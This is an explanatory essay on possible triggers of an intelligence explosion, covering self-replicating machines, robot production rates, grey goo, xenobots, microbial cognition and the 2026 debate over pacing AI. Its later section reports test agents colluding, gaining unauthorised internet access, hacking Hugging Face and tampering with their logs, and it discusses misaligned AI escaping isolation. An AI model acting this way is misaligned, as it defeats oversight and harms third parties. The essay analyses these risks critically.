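Von Neumann showed that self-reproduction involves no logical contradiction, but he did not show how to build a real machine that does it. In his first version, the machine floats among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts, such as girders and artificial muscles, and picks out the ones it needs. It uses no fuel and never repairs itself. He admitted that assuming ready-made parts threw away half of the problem, and perhaps the more important half. Before a real robot can be built, somebody has to mine the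 ore, refine the metal and make the chips.

### Moravec's generations and Joy's warning

In the late 1990s Hans Moravec forecast four generations of general-purpose robots, with roughly the brainpower of a lizard around 2010, a mouse around 2020, a monkey around 2030 and a human around 2040. The mouse-like robots would learn from experience, the monkey-like ones would try out actions in a simulated world before acting, and the human-like ones would reason.

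The abilities have arrived in a different order. AI systems now produce original mathematical proofs, while most humanoid robots can't do much useful work. Moravec himself noticed the reason in the 1980s. It is easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox.

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, gave the best-known warning about machines that copy themselves. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to meeting Ray Kurzweil at a conference in 1998. He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which means building things at the scale of molecules. The Register (2000) identified destructive self-replication as his main concern. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a self-copying machine can become many.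 Joy also argued that small groups could misuse these technologies because they would not need large facilities or rare raw materials.

This is much more plausible for an engineered microbe than for a robot. A microbe can multiply in a flask of broth, but a robot needs chips, motors and gears from large, specialised factories. A small group might steal a robot's design, but it couldn't make copies without those factories. To reproduce without human help, Joy's robots would have to replicate the whole industry that makes their parts.

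### Three feedback loops

In 2025, researchers at Forethought distinguished three ways AI could speed up its own growth. In the first, AI improves its software while the chips stay the same. In the second, AI also designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots build more of everything that chips depend on, including chip factories, power stations and mines.

The gains multiply, so if the software becomes twice as efficient, each chip becomes twice as fast and there are twice as many chips, a company can run eight times as many AI researchers. But the loops have very different delays. A company can start using better software within days, while a new chip design usually takes more than a year to reach customers and a new chip factory takes several years to build. The software loop could therefore start first, though it could also run out first because there must be some limit to what a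 fixed set of chips can do.

Only the third loop needs robots, and even that could begin without them. This loop could lead to an *industrial explosion*, a runaway growth of physical production as robots and factories build more robots and factories. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases. First, AI directs human workers, for example by telling an untrained person through a headset which part to fit next. Then robots and factories build more of themselves without human labour. Finally, factories build products with atomic precision.

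### How fast a robot workforce could double

Suppose a robot does enough work in one year to pay for building another robot. If all the robots work on building robots and none wear out, their number doubles every year. More generally, if each robot builds b robots a year and a fraction w of the stock wears out, the stock is multiplied each year by

1 + b − w

| Robots built per robot each year (b) | Fraction that wears out each year (w) | Doubling time |
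|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 months |
| 1 | 0.1 | 13 months |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 25 months |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Never |

The third row could describe robots that take two years to earn back their cost, or robots that do so in one year but spend half their time making things for people. If the number of robots doubles every year, a thousand become about a million after ten years and a billion after twenty. This growth is exponential, and the doubling time shortens only if robots become cheaper, more productive or longer-lasting.

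It is hard to work out what a robot really costs. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour that costs $30 an hour. That doesn't mean the number of robots could double every six weeks. The owner can spend the savings on more robots only if somebody builds them, which requires more motors, chips, electricity and factories, and the industries that supply these need more machines too.

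To include all of this, Binder used the American government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Von Neumann had worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when it produces all its own inputs. Binder applied this method to an economy in which robots replace all human labour, and found that physical output could double roughly every year. It still doubled in well under two years when he allowed for construction time. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the result would hardly change, because they make up a small part of total output.

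Ordinary economies grow far more slowly because they run short of workers. A second factory is of little use if nobody can staff it, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Robots would remove that limit, and Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months.

He assumes no new technology, so the growth doesn't depend on research and can't slow down because ideas get harder to find. That is an advantage over the software loop, because a second factory can be identical to the first, while each software improvement has to be new. Davidson and MacAskill also think the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. They discuss whether production could eventually double every week, but that would require very different technology, since nobody can build a modern factory in a week.

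### What could slow it down

Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right machines. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots, and too few of the machine tools needed to build them. If AI that could do all human work at a competitive price arrived today, he expects total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

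Raw materials are a weaker obstacle than they seem. Mining accounts for about 1% of output, so even if it became five times as expensive, it would absorb only about another 4% of output. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them would damage the climate. An economy that relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead would take closer to two years than one to double.

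Factories and parts would limit the early years more. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that with unlimited funding, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Even if existing suppliers sold to nobody else, they could support only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year.

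They then imagined that robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that demand soared. They think that in that case the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million robots working as fast as people, day and night, would replace about 42 million people on 40-hour weeks, a small fraction of the billions who do physical work. The production estimate leaves out help from the robots or from very capable AI, so production could grow faster once the first few million robots were at work.

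Dexterity may be the hardest limit to assess. Binder argues that robots don't need human-like hands, because amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-fingered hooks, and engineers can fix a tool directly to a robot's arm. But the amputees had human minds to guide the hooks, so robots with simple hands would depend even more on better AI. Denain and Rivière mention that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has about 50 actuators in each hand. If most manufacturers adopted hands this complex, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more, although warehouse work doesn't require such hands.

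Some tasks might be impossible to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This argument works if most people can learn the remaining task quickly, but much less well if the task is repairing the machines that print advanced chips, which few people know how to do.

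Governments could also forbid this kind of robot industry. Binder thinks that the profits would tempt some country to allow it, and that the others would then fall behind in industry and weapons. Vinge made the same argument about AI, but in both cases the leading countries might all agree to stop. A growing industry of mines, factories and power stations would also be much harder to hide than a program.

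### The robots of 2026

Factories used 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That was 9% more than a year earlier, and at that rate the number would double about every eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots during the year, 59% of them in China. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, which would be steady rather than explosive growth.

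General-purpose robots are much rarer. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They aren't confident that this trend will last, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Four-legged robots are more established, with about 81,000 made in 2025, mostly for inspection, security and surveillance.

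Price is no longer the main problem. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder reports that the best robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and language models can direct robot arms and fly drones. These are real advances, but robots are a long way from being able to run a mine or build a chip factory.

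### Where robots come in

Robots could trigger an intelligence explosion if dexterity came before intelligence. Animals move skilfully without doing any research, so engineers might conceivably build robots that could do most factory work but could not help design AI. Such robots could build more robots and vast numbers of chips while people still did the research. By 2026, though, AI was contributing to research at the leading companies, while humanoid robots were still mostly demonstration models. Software therefore looks far more likely to come first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) likewise discusses the industrial explosion after rapid progress in AI and a technology explosion.

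Once AI could control them well, robots would extend an intelligence explosion from software to chips, energy and everything else people make. If the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, as Cunningham and colleagues think it probably still is, robots might keep the explosion going by increasing the supply of chips.

A shortage of robots isn't yet holding AI back, because human workers build the data centres and chip factories. In the period Cunningham and colleagues studied, the leading laboratories roughly tripled their chips each year, faster than the yearly doubling Binder expects from a fully automated economy. Laboratories can do this for a while by buying a larger share of the chips the world produces. Once that share can't grow much further, their supply of chips can grow only as fast as industry does, and robots would then make an enormous difference.

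## Could microbes or other tiny organisms be the trigger?

Microbes copy themselves quickly and, unlike robots, don't need factories to do it. A gut bacterium with plenty of food divides about every twenty minutes. If nothing slowed this growth, a single cell weighing a trillionth of a gram would have about 4,700 tonnes of descendants after a day, and after two days they would weigh several thousand times as much as the Earth. In practice, the food runs out within hours.

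Nobody seems to have worked out a theory in which microbes cause a technological singularity. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote that there are many possible paths to a singularity, but most seem to depend on intelligent software running on ever more powerful hardware. Tiny organisms and machines do appear in a novel, an engineering forecast, laboratory experiments and a mathematical model that all involve some kind of runaway process, and also in one well-known piece of pseudoscience. It would be unfair to judge all of these by the same standard because, unlike a biologist who counts generations in a dish, a novelist who invents thinking cells isn't making a claim that anyone could refute.

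### Thinking cells in *Blood Music*

Greg Bear's story *Blood Music*, which Vinge cited in 1993, is the closest thing to a microbial intelligence explosion. Bear published it in June 1983, five months after Vinge's *Omni* column, and expanded it into a novel two years later.

The main character, Vergil Ulam, shares a surname with von Neumann's friend. He turns his own white blood cells into simple computers. When his employer orders him to destroy the cells, he injects them into himself to smuggle them out. They multiply, rewrite their own genes and soon become self-aware. They correct his short sight, make him stronger and cleverer, and then spread to other people, some of whom can talk to the cells inside them. Eventually the cells absorb most of the living things in North America into a region 7,000 kilometres wide, and leave for a form of existence in which thought needs no physical body.

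The white blood cells in Bear's story live and evolve like microbes, although they aren't microbes. The plot follows Good's argument closely, because the cells use their intelligence to alter the genes that produce it. The SF Encyclopedia points out that Bear includes people who are immune to the change, which lets readers follow events from a human point of view.

Real cells would have trouble thinking together at that speed. Without nerves, they communicate mostly by releasing molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid, and the time this takes grows with the square of the distance. A small molecule in water crosses ten micrometres, about the width of a white blood cell, in roughly a tenth of a second, but it takes more than a day to cross one centimetre, which is a thousand times as far. Animals avoid this delay with nerve cells, which send electrical pulses. Bear's cells could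 presumably have invented something similar, but they would have had to be clever before they could think quickly together.

### Grey goo

Eric Drexler, who had suggested confining superhuman machines, described an *assembler* in *Engines of Creation* (1986). This machine, smaller than a living cell, would build things from individual atoms. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces the design. A box supports a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long, a device behind the box reads instructions from a tape, and conveyors bring in molecules. Drexler estimated that a self-copying version with several arms and a simple computer would need fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe.

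If the assembler adds a million atoms a second, it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is close to the time a bacterium takes. One assembler working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also makes copies, there is time for 36 doublings, and the total is

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

or about 69 billion. Drexler added that the assemblers would weigh a ton in less than a day. This is easy to check, because a billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg. Reaching a tonne takes 66 doublings, or a little over 18 hours. By the same arithmetic, the assemblers would outweigh all life on Earth after about 30 hours.

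This scenario became known as grey goo. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas worked out what would slow it down. Replicators spreading from a single place on a wind of 10 metres a second would take about 23 days to reach the other side of the world. They might also run short of sulphur, because the designs of the time required much more of it than living things contain. Waiting to collect enough could make each round of copying take up to 41 times as long.

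The replicators would also give off heat. Freitas calculated that if they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would run hotter, so people would notice them sooner. None of this makes grey goo impossible, and somebody could avoid most of the travel delay by releasing replicators in thousands of places at once. But Freitas thought such replicators would be very hard to design and were highly unlikely to arise by accident.

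Grey goo could destroy the world without any human or machine becoming more intelligent, so even the fastest kind would not be an intelligence explosion. The 69-billionth assembler follows the same instruction tape as the first and is no better at anything. The doubling time stays at 1,000 seconds, so the growth is exponential at best. Copying matters more in AI research, because each extra AI researcher can look for improvements that all the others can then use, while an assembler only makes more assemblers.

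Joy's 2000 essay made self-copying machines a public worry, but Drexler himself (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". He and Chris Phoenix had argued in a technical paper that machines that don't copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things atom by atom. If so, nobody has a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require. Drexler wished he had described a factory the size of a desktop printer before people began to imagine swarms. He also regretted the catchy name and thought "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention.

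Drexler had changed his mind about how likely grey goo was and how much attention it deserved, but he still held that no physical law forbids it. His argument about incentives gives good reason to doubt that an accident or an ordinary business would produce grey goo, but weaker reason to doubt that someone who wants a weapon would. He wrote that the chief danger was what people might choose to do with the technology.

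### Frog cells that gather copies

Biologists have built xenobots, which are clusters of cells from the frog *Xenopus laevis* that can copy themselves and are usually less than a millimetre across. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) put these clusters in a dish with loose frog cells. As the clusters swam, they pushed the loose cells into piles. Over the next few days, some piles grew into new clusters that also swam and could make piles of their own.

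The process soon stopped with ordinary round clusters, which produced only one new generation in four of five trials and two in the fifth. The team then had a supercomputer search for a better shape. After months, it arrived at one that looked like Pac-Man, the video game character with a wedge-shaped mouth. Kriegman said no human engineer would have thought of it, according to the University of Vermont's *Team Builds First Living Robots That Can Reproduce*. Parents of this shape produced four generations of descendants.

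Xenobots can't make the cells they gather, so somebody has to supply them, much as the first version of von Neumann's machine needed ready-made parts. If each cluster leaves fewer than one working copy on average, the line dies out. Xenobots also don't form a loop of improvement with AI, because they did nothing to improve the program that improved them.

Joshua Bongard, one of the leaders of the team that created the xenobots, said in TRT World's *No cause for concern* that they did not keep him awake at night and that he worried more about the next pandemic. The xenobots never left the laboratory, and the team could easily destroy them.

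A cell that grows its own material would be closer to real reproduction. *Scientists Build Fully Synthetic Life Form That Can Eat and Reproduce* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a July 2026 claim that scientists had built a synthetic cell that feeds, grows and replicates like a natural one. If the claim holds up, this would be a remarkable achievement in biology. But natural bacteria have done the same for billions of years without starting an intelligence explosion, so a synthetic cell would also need a way to become more intelligent.

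### Do bacteria think?

In *Global Brain* (2000), Howard Bloom, an American writer and former publicist for rock musicians, argued that bacteria formed the first worldwide mind. He said they had exchanged information across the planet for about three and a half billion years, through chemical signals and by passing genes to one another. He thought bacteria had everything a group needs in order to learn: some members who conform, others who try new things, and ways to judge the results, move resources to whatever works, and compete with other groups.

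The biology he started from is sound. Bacteria do pass genes to other bacteria, even of different species, and genes for antibiotic resistance have spread around the world this way. A single bacterium can also have a very short memory, even without a brain. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in short, straight runs and then tumbles to face a new direction. It compares the concentration of food now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often if the concentration is rising.

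In *quorum sensing*, each bacterium releases a signal molecule and detects how much of it has built up. When enough bacteria are nearby, the concentration passes a threshold and the whole population switches on certain genes. Some bacteria begin to glow, and others release toxins or build a protective film. This can look like a sudden collective decision.

Westerhoff, Brooks and colleagues (2014) explain in *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* where such memories could be stored. A small molecule runs through all its possible shapes within about a hundredth of a second, so its present shape holds no record of its past. Large molecules change more slowly, and the packaging around DNA can take hours or days to settle after refolding. To show how little machinery is needed, the paper describes a computer model of how cells respond to cortisol, a stress hormone. With one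 feedback loop and one loop that acts in advance, the model learned from earlier stress and anticipated the next pulse of the hormone.

Whether microbes count as intelligent depends on the definition. Westerhoff and colleagues propose that if we leave "human" and "brain" out of the definition, all living things show at least some features of intelligence, though they deliberately don't offer a definition of their own. The philosopher Pamela Lyon, in *The cognitive cell*, calls the idea that microbes know their world "controversial but unoriginal", since biologists were discussing it at the start of the twentieth century. She quotes Karl Popper's remark that "from the amoeba to Einstein is just one step", but notes that he was partly joking. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* claims more cautiously that microbial communities have rudimentary cognitive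 abilities, and suggests that nerve cells later developed from the same electrical properties of cell membranes.

Bloom's global brain requires much more than density sensing and gene sharing. Bacteria that switch on a gene when their population is dense enough are using one of a few responses that evolution gave them. A resistance gene that spreads around the world over several years helps the bacteria that receive it survive a drug, but it doesn't make them better at evolving new resistance genes. Nobody has shown that the world's bacteria store a shared representation of anything or use one to plan.

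Bacteria improve over time because they evolve. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began tracking the evolution of twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks. After 50,000 generations, they grew about 70% faster than their ancestor when the two competed for the same food, but roughly two-thirds of that gain came in the first 10,000 generations. The improvement may never stop completely, but it has been slowing down, whereas an intelligence explosion would speed up. Lenski's flasks are a simple, constant environment, so bacteria evolving elsewhere may have more room to improve.

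People could also try to engineer smarter microbes. Westerhoff and colleagues hope that synthetic biologists will build intelligent molecular networks, first in computer simulations and then in living cells. This is a research proposal, not a theory of how an intelligence explosion would start. People or AI systems would supply the intelligence for the design work, at least until the cells could contribute.

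### Timewave Zero

Terence McKenna, an American writer on psychedelic drugs, made the most exact forecast of the great event. He and his brother ate psilocybin mushrooms in the Colombian Amazon in 1971, and he credited the mushrooms with leading him to a theory he later called Timewave Zero. In the theory, the mushrooms' role is to reveal the event, not to cause it.

McKenna started from the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese divination book with 64 figures of six lines each. He counted how many lines change from each figure to the next in the traditional order, and combined the numbers into a jagged graph of history. A fall in the graph is supposed to mean that the world is gaining "novelty", his word for new and more complex connections of every kind. The graph reaches zero at the end date, when novelty is at its greatest.

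The pattern repeats on scales that shrink by a factor of 64. One cycle lasts about 67 years, and the smaller ones last 384 days, 6 days, 2¼ hours and about 2 minutes. Infinitely many cycles of McKenna's wave fit in before the end date, just as infinitely many generations of AI would fit into a finite time if each took half as long as the last. Writing down a formula with a finite-time singularity is easier than showing that anything in the world follows it.

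McKenna took the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 as the start of the last 67-year cycle, which put its end in mid-November 2012. He later moved the end date to 21 December 2012, when a long cycle in the Maya calendar ended. He died in 2000, and the date passed without any sign of the event.

The mathematician Matthew Watkins had already found a serious fault in 1996. He checked the construction step by step and showed that a step called the "half twist" had no mathematical justification. It reversed some of the numbers partway through, and without it the graph would have a different shape. This matters because McKenna's evidence was that the graph's peaks and troughs matched history. John Sheliak, a physicist who sympathised with the theory, later produced a corrected wave and thought it fitted history even better. If two different graphs can both seem to fit, the fit is weak evidence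 for either. Nobody had a way to measure novelty without looking at the graph first, and almost any century contained enough wars, inventions and religions to match a dip.

Timewave Zero is pseudoscience for these reasons, and the mushrooms have little to do with it. A chemist can get a good idea from a dream and then test it in a laboratory. The only test of McKenna's theory was its predicted date, which he had already moved once.

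### When cells really do reach infinity

There is one rigorous result in which microbes produce a singularity, though it has nothing to do with technology. Starving slime mould amoebae release a chemical and crawl towards higher concentrations of it, so they gather into clumps. In 1970 Evelyn Keller and Lee Segel published equations for this behaviour. In the simplest two-dimensional form, with the units scaled to remove most of the constants, they are

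∂u/∂t = ∇²u − ∇·(u∇v)

−∇²v = u

Here u is the density of cells at each point, and v is the concentration of the chemical. The term ∇²u describes the random wandering that spreads the cells out, and the other term on the right describes their movement towards the chemical. According to the second equation, the cells produce the chemical. A denser clump therefore attracts cells more strongly and becomes denser still.

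Which effect wins depends on M, the total amount of cells in these units. Mathematicians can show this by following R, the average squared distance of the cells from their centre. On an unlimited flat surface, it changes at a constant rate:

dR/dt = 4 × (1 − M/8π)

If M is less than 8π (about 25.1), R grows and the cells spread out. If M is greater than 8π, R shrinks at a steady rate that would make it negative after a finite time. R is an average of squares and can't be negative, so the solution must break down before then, when the density becomes infinite somewhere.

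For example, if R starts at 1 and M is 16π, R falls by 4 per unit of time, so the breakdown comes before time 0.25. If M is only 10% above the critical value, R falls by 0.4 per unit of time, and the breakdown comes before time 2.5. If M is half the critical value, R rises by 2 per unit of time and the cells never collapse.

Real amoebae take up space, so their density can't become infinite. The equations treat them as a smooth fluid that can be compressed without limit, and the infinity marks the moment when this simplification fails, as with the population formula that reached infinity in 2026. When researchers add a rule that cells can't enter a full space, the model produces clumps with high but finite density. The real amoebae form a small slug, which crawls away and turns into a stalk topped with spores.

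Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, complains in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that the technological singularity is not a mathematical singularity, because many of its supporters argue only for exponential growth. The Keller–Segel model, which describes how microbes gather by moving toward a chemical they release, can produce a mathematical singularity in which cell density becomes infinite, but this is unrelated to technology.

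### Four tests for any proposed trigger

A claim that something will trigger an intelligence explosion should include a mechanism, a measurable quantity, a reason why the loop gets stronger with each cycle, and a result that would prove the claim wrong. The table applies these tests to the accounts above and to the argument about AI.

| Account | Stated mechanism | Measurable quantity | Reason the loop strengthens | Result that would refute it |
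|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Blood Music* | Cells rewrite their own genes | None needed in a story | Cleverer cells make better changes | None, since it is fiction |
| Grey goo | Assemblers copy themselves from a tape | Number or mass of copies | None, since the copies are identical | Proof that such copying cannot work outdoors |
| Xenobots | Clusters gather loose cells | Generations of copies | None | Copying that stops after a few generations, as it did |
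| Bloom's global brain | Bacteria exchange signals and genes | None for the "brain" as a whole | None that anyone has shown | None stated |
| Timewave Zero | None | None for "novelty" | Cycles shorten by definition | An uneventful end date, as in 2012 |
| Keller–Segel model | Cells follow their own chemical signal | Density of cells | Denser clumps attract more cells | Finite density in real clumps, as observed |
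| AI improving AI | AI does AI research | Training efficiency or test scores | Better AI does more or better research | Slowing progress on fixed chips after AI takes over the research |

Xenobots and grey goo fail the third test for an intelligence explosion, but that doesn't make them bad science or engineering. Kriegman and colleagues never claimed that their frog cells would become more intelligent, and Drexler was writing about self-replication.

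Some critics would place the AI argument near the bottom of such a table. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that some dismiss claims about the singularity as "speculative and empirically unsound, if not pseudo-scientific", and that supporters disagree about its causes, its timing and whether the superior minds would be machines or enhanced people. The critics' charge is fair against some versions of the argument, because no observation could refute the claim that an explosion will come eventually if every delay is explained as a temporary obstacle.

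*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a more specific problem, measurement, among Walsh's objections, since a forecast of rapidly growing intelligence means little without an agreed measure of it. The economists' models partly avoid this problem by using training efficiency, which measures how few resources people need to produce a known ability. It is less informative about abilities that no system has yet shown.

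The AI argument remains undecided on the third test, because estimates of the return to research fall on both sides of the threshold. The fourth test is easier to describe than to run, and even a clear failure would rule out only a runaway through software, not an explosion driven by new chips and factories.

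## What do people fear from an intelligence explosion, and how do critics describe the idea?

People who fear an intelligence explosion have to explain how rapid AI progress would lead to harm, since speed alone would not hurt anyone. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe three ways this could happen: people could lose oversight of AI research, one company or state could gain a decisive lead, or new means of attack could spread before anyone had built defences. All three would also be dangers if progress were slow, but speed makes each worse in a different way.

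### Research that outruns review

As AI systems do more of the research, an AI company's staff see less of what is going on and gradually lose the skill to spot mistakes. Some of these systems may be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their makers did not intend. A misaligned system could pass its aims on to the successor it helps to train, or break out of the isolated computers it runs on. Each generation would be more capable than the last, and so harder to stop.

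The speed of research matters because human review doesn't speed up with it. A team that can check 100 changes a week can review everything if its researchers make 100, but only a tenth if AI systems make 1,000. Other AI systems could check the rest, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI for oversight.

Slow progress would not remove this danger, which has already appeared without an intelligence explosion. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that were meant to work separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

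People can fear losing control of AI even if they expect it to progress gradually. Paul Christiano, who has long argued for a gradual takeoff, now sees a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

### A lead that grows by itself

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable.

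A state with that kind of advantage might be able to disable another country's computer systems, and a company might use it to manipulate its regulators. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. Even the prospect of such a lead could be dangerous, because a country that expects to fall hopelessly behind has a reason to attack while it still can. The lead would shrink if rivals could copy the leader's methods, as Robin Hanson expected.

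This fear also has a slower version. A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who can refuse to help. If a government replaced most of them with obedient AI systems over twenty years, its leader would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

### Attacks that come before defences

AI can speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person after another.

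Suppose it takes 12 months to design either a dangerous virus or a vaccine against it, and another 12 months to make the vaccine and give it to everyone. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the virus takes a little over one month and the vaccine a little over 13. Even if both sides start at the same time, the vaccine still comes 12 months after the virus, but an attacker can now use those 12 months to design ten more viruses instead of one.

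Even at the slower pace, a single engineered virus could kill enormous numbers of people before a vaccine was ready, so better medical defences would be useful whether or not AI progress explodes. Attackers and defenders are more evenly matched in computer security, because AI can find and repair weaknesses as fast as it can exploit them, although organisations may be slow to install the repairs.

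Luuk breaks the fastest kind of catastrophe into steps to find out which would take time. A superintelligent AI would have to exist, know enough to do great harm, use that knowledge to gain control over something dangerous, and then misuse that control. Luuk counts a step as fast if it takes no more than a couple of weeks. The catastrophe would not be fast if the AI first had to learn something through laboratory experiments, which take months or years.

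That leaves two fast routes. Somebody may already have built a dangerous system with weak security, or everything the AI needs may be digital. Luuk advises restricting what AI systems can do and which secrets they can read, instead of trying to limit their intelligence. This would also help against slow dangers if the restrictions held, which OpenAI's did not in July.

### What Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors claim

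The paper by Chan and colleagues came out on 28 September 2026 and attracted attention mainly because of its authors. The 22 include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who made some of the earlier estimates of whether AI research could accelerate itself, also contributed.

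They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The definition does not require infinite growth. They claim that AI systems are on track to automate most, possibly all, AI research within a few years, and that this *could* trigger an explosion through better software alone. Some press coverage was less careful. In *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) wrote for Axios that self-improving models "will" create one, though he added later that the authors consider it far from certain.

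Chan and colleagues estimate that a single company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They start from OpenAI's chips, which can produce about 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model writes) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to eight hours. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Because a day's work could take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, they put the range at 2 million to 200 million.

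The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than today's. It also assumes that the company would devote all of its capacity for running models to these systems, leaving none for paying customers.

Chan and colleagues calculate that, if nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about 17 months of AI taking over all the research. They use averages from three areas of AI in which Ho and Whitfill had estimated the return to research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9.

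In two of the three areas, however, the 90% range extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The calculation also uses a λ of 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is suspiciously high, since λ should be at most 1. Chan and colleagues warn that the growing supply of chips may have biased the estimates upwards.

If λ is 1 and the return to research stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, which hardly changes the conclusion. But if the true return is below 1 and the bias has pushed the estimate above 1, the speed-up never happens.

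They acknowledge that they know little about the other obstacles. They say the evidence on chips is mixed, and they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they think the feedback is not yet strong enough but is getting closer. They also give reasons the harm might be smaller than they fear. For example, AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it does in general, or it might speed up safety research too.

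The paper overstates the evidence in one place, where it describes 26% of Anthropic's research work as "autonomously completed" with only high-level supervision. Anthropic used the word "leads", and its graph showed no tasks that Claude completed autonomously.

The paper makes three recommendations to governments. The first is to collect information from AI companies. Companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their spending between people and chips. Governments could also place independent auditors inside the companies.

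Second, they want ways to slow an explosion down, including safety requirements for continuing development, the option to shut down particular experiments, and tools for checking that countries keep to any agreement they sign. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from Chan's research organisation, GovAI, calls one proposal a "speed limit" on the growth of capabilities.

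Finally, they want emergency plans and stronger defences before an explosion starts, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow afterwards. They admit that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing down every company except its favourite.

Most of the reporting rules would be worth having even without an intelligence explosion, and they would give economists the data needed to estimate whether one is likely. A limit on the speed of progress is harder to justify on present evidence because it would certainly delay medical and other benefits to prevent something that may not happen.

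### Amodei's call to slow the frontier

Two weeks earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had asked for something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared what a more capable group of agents might do if it behaved like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

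Amodei proposed a three-step plan that did not include stopping AI development. AI companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have been nearly useless, because the models of the time were so weak that studying them would have revealed little about the dangers. Today's models misbehave in ways people can learn from, so he believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

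In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined possible legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still thought a complete halt was neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed that progress should be slower. Others distrusted Amodei's motives. In *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, Huang and Isaac quote David Sacks, a technology adviser to Donald Trump, who told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic". He said that if they didn't want to build superintelligence, they could simply agree not to.

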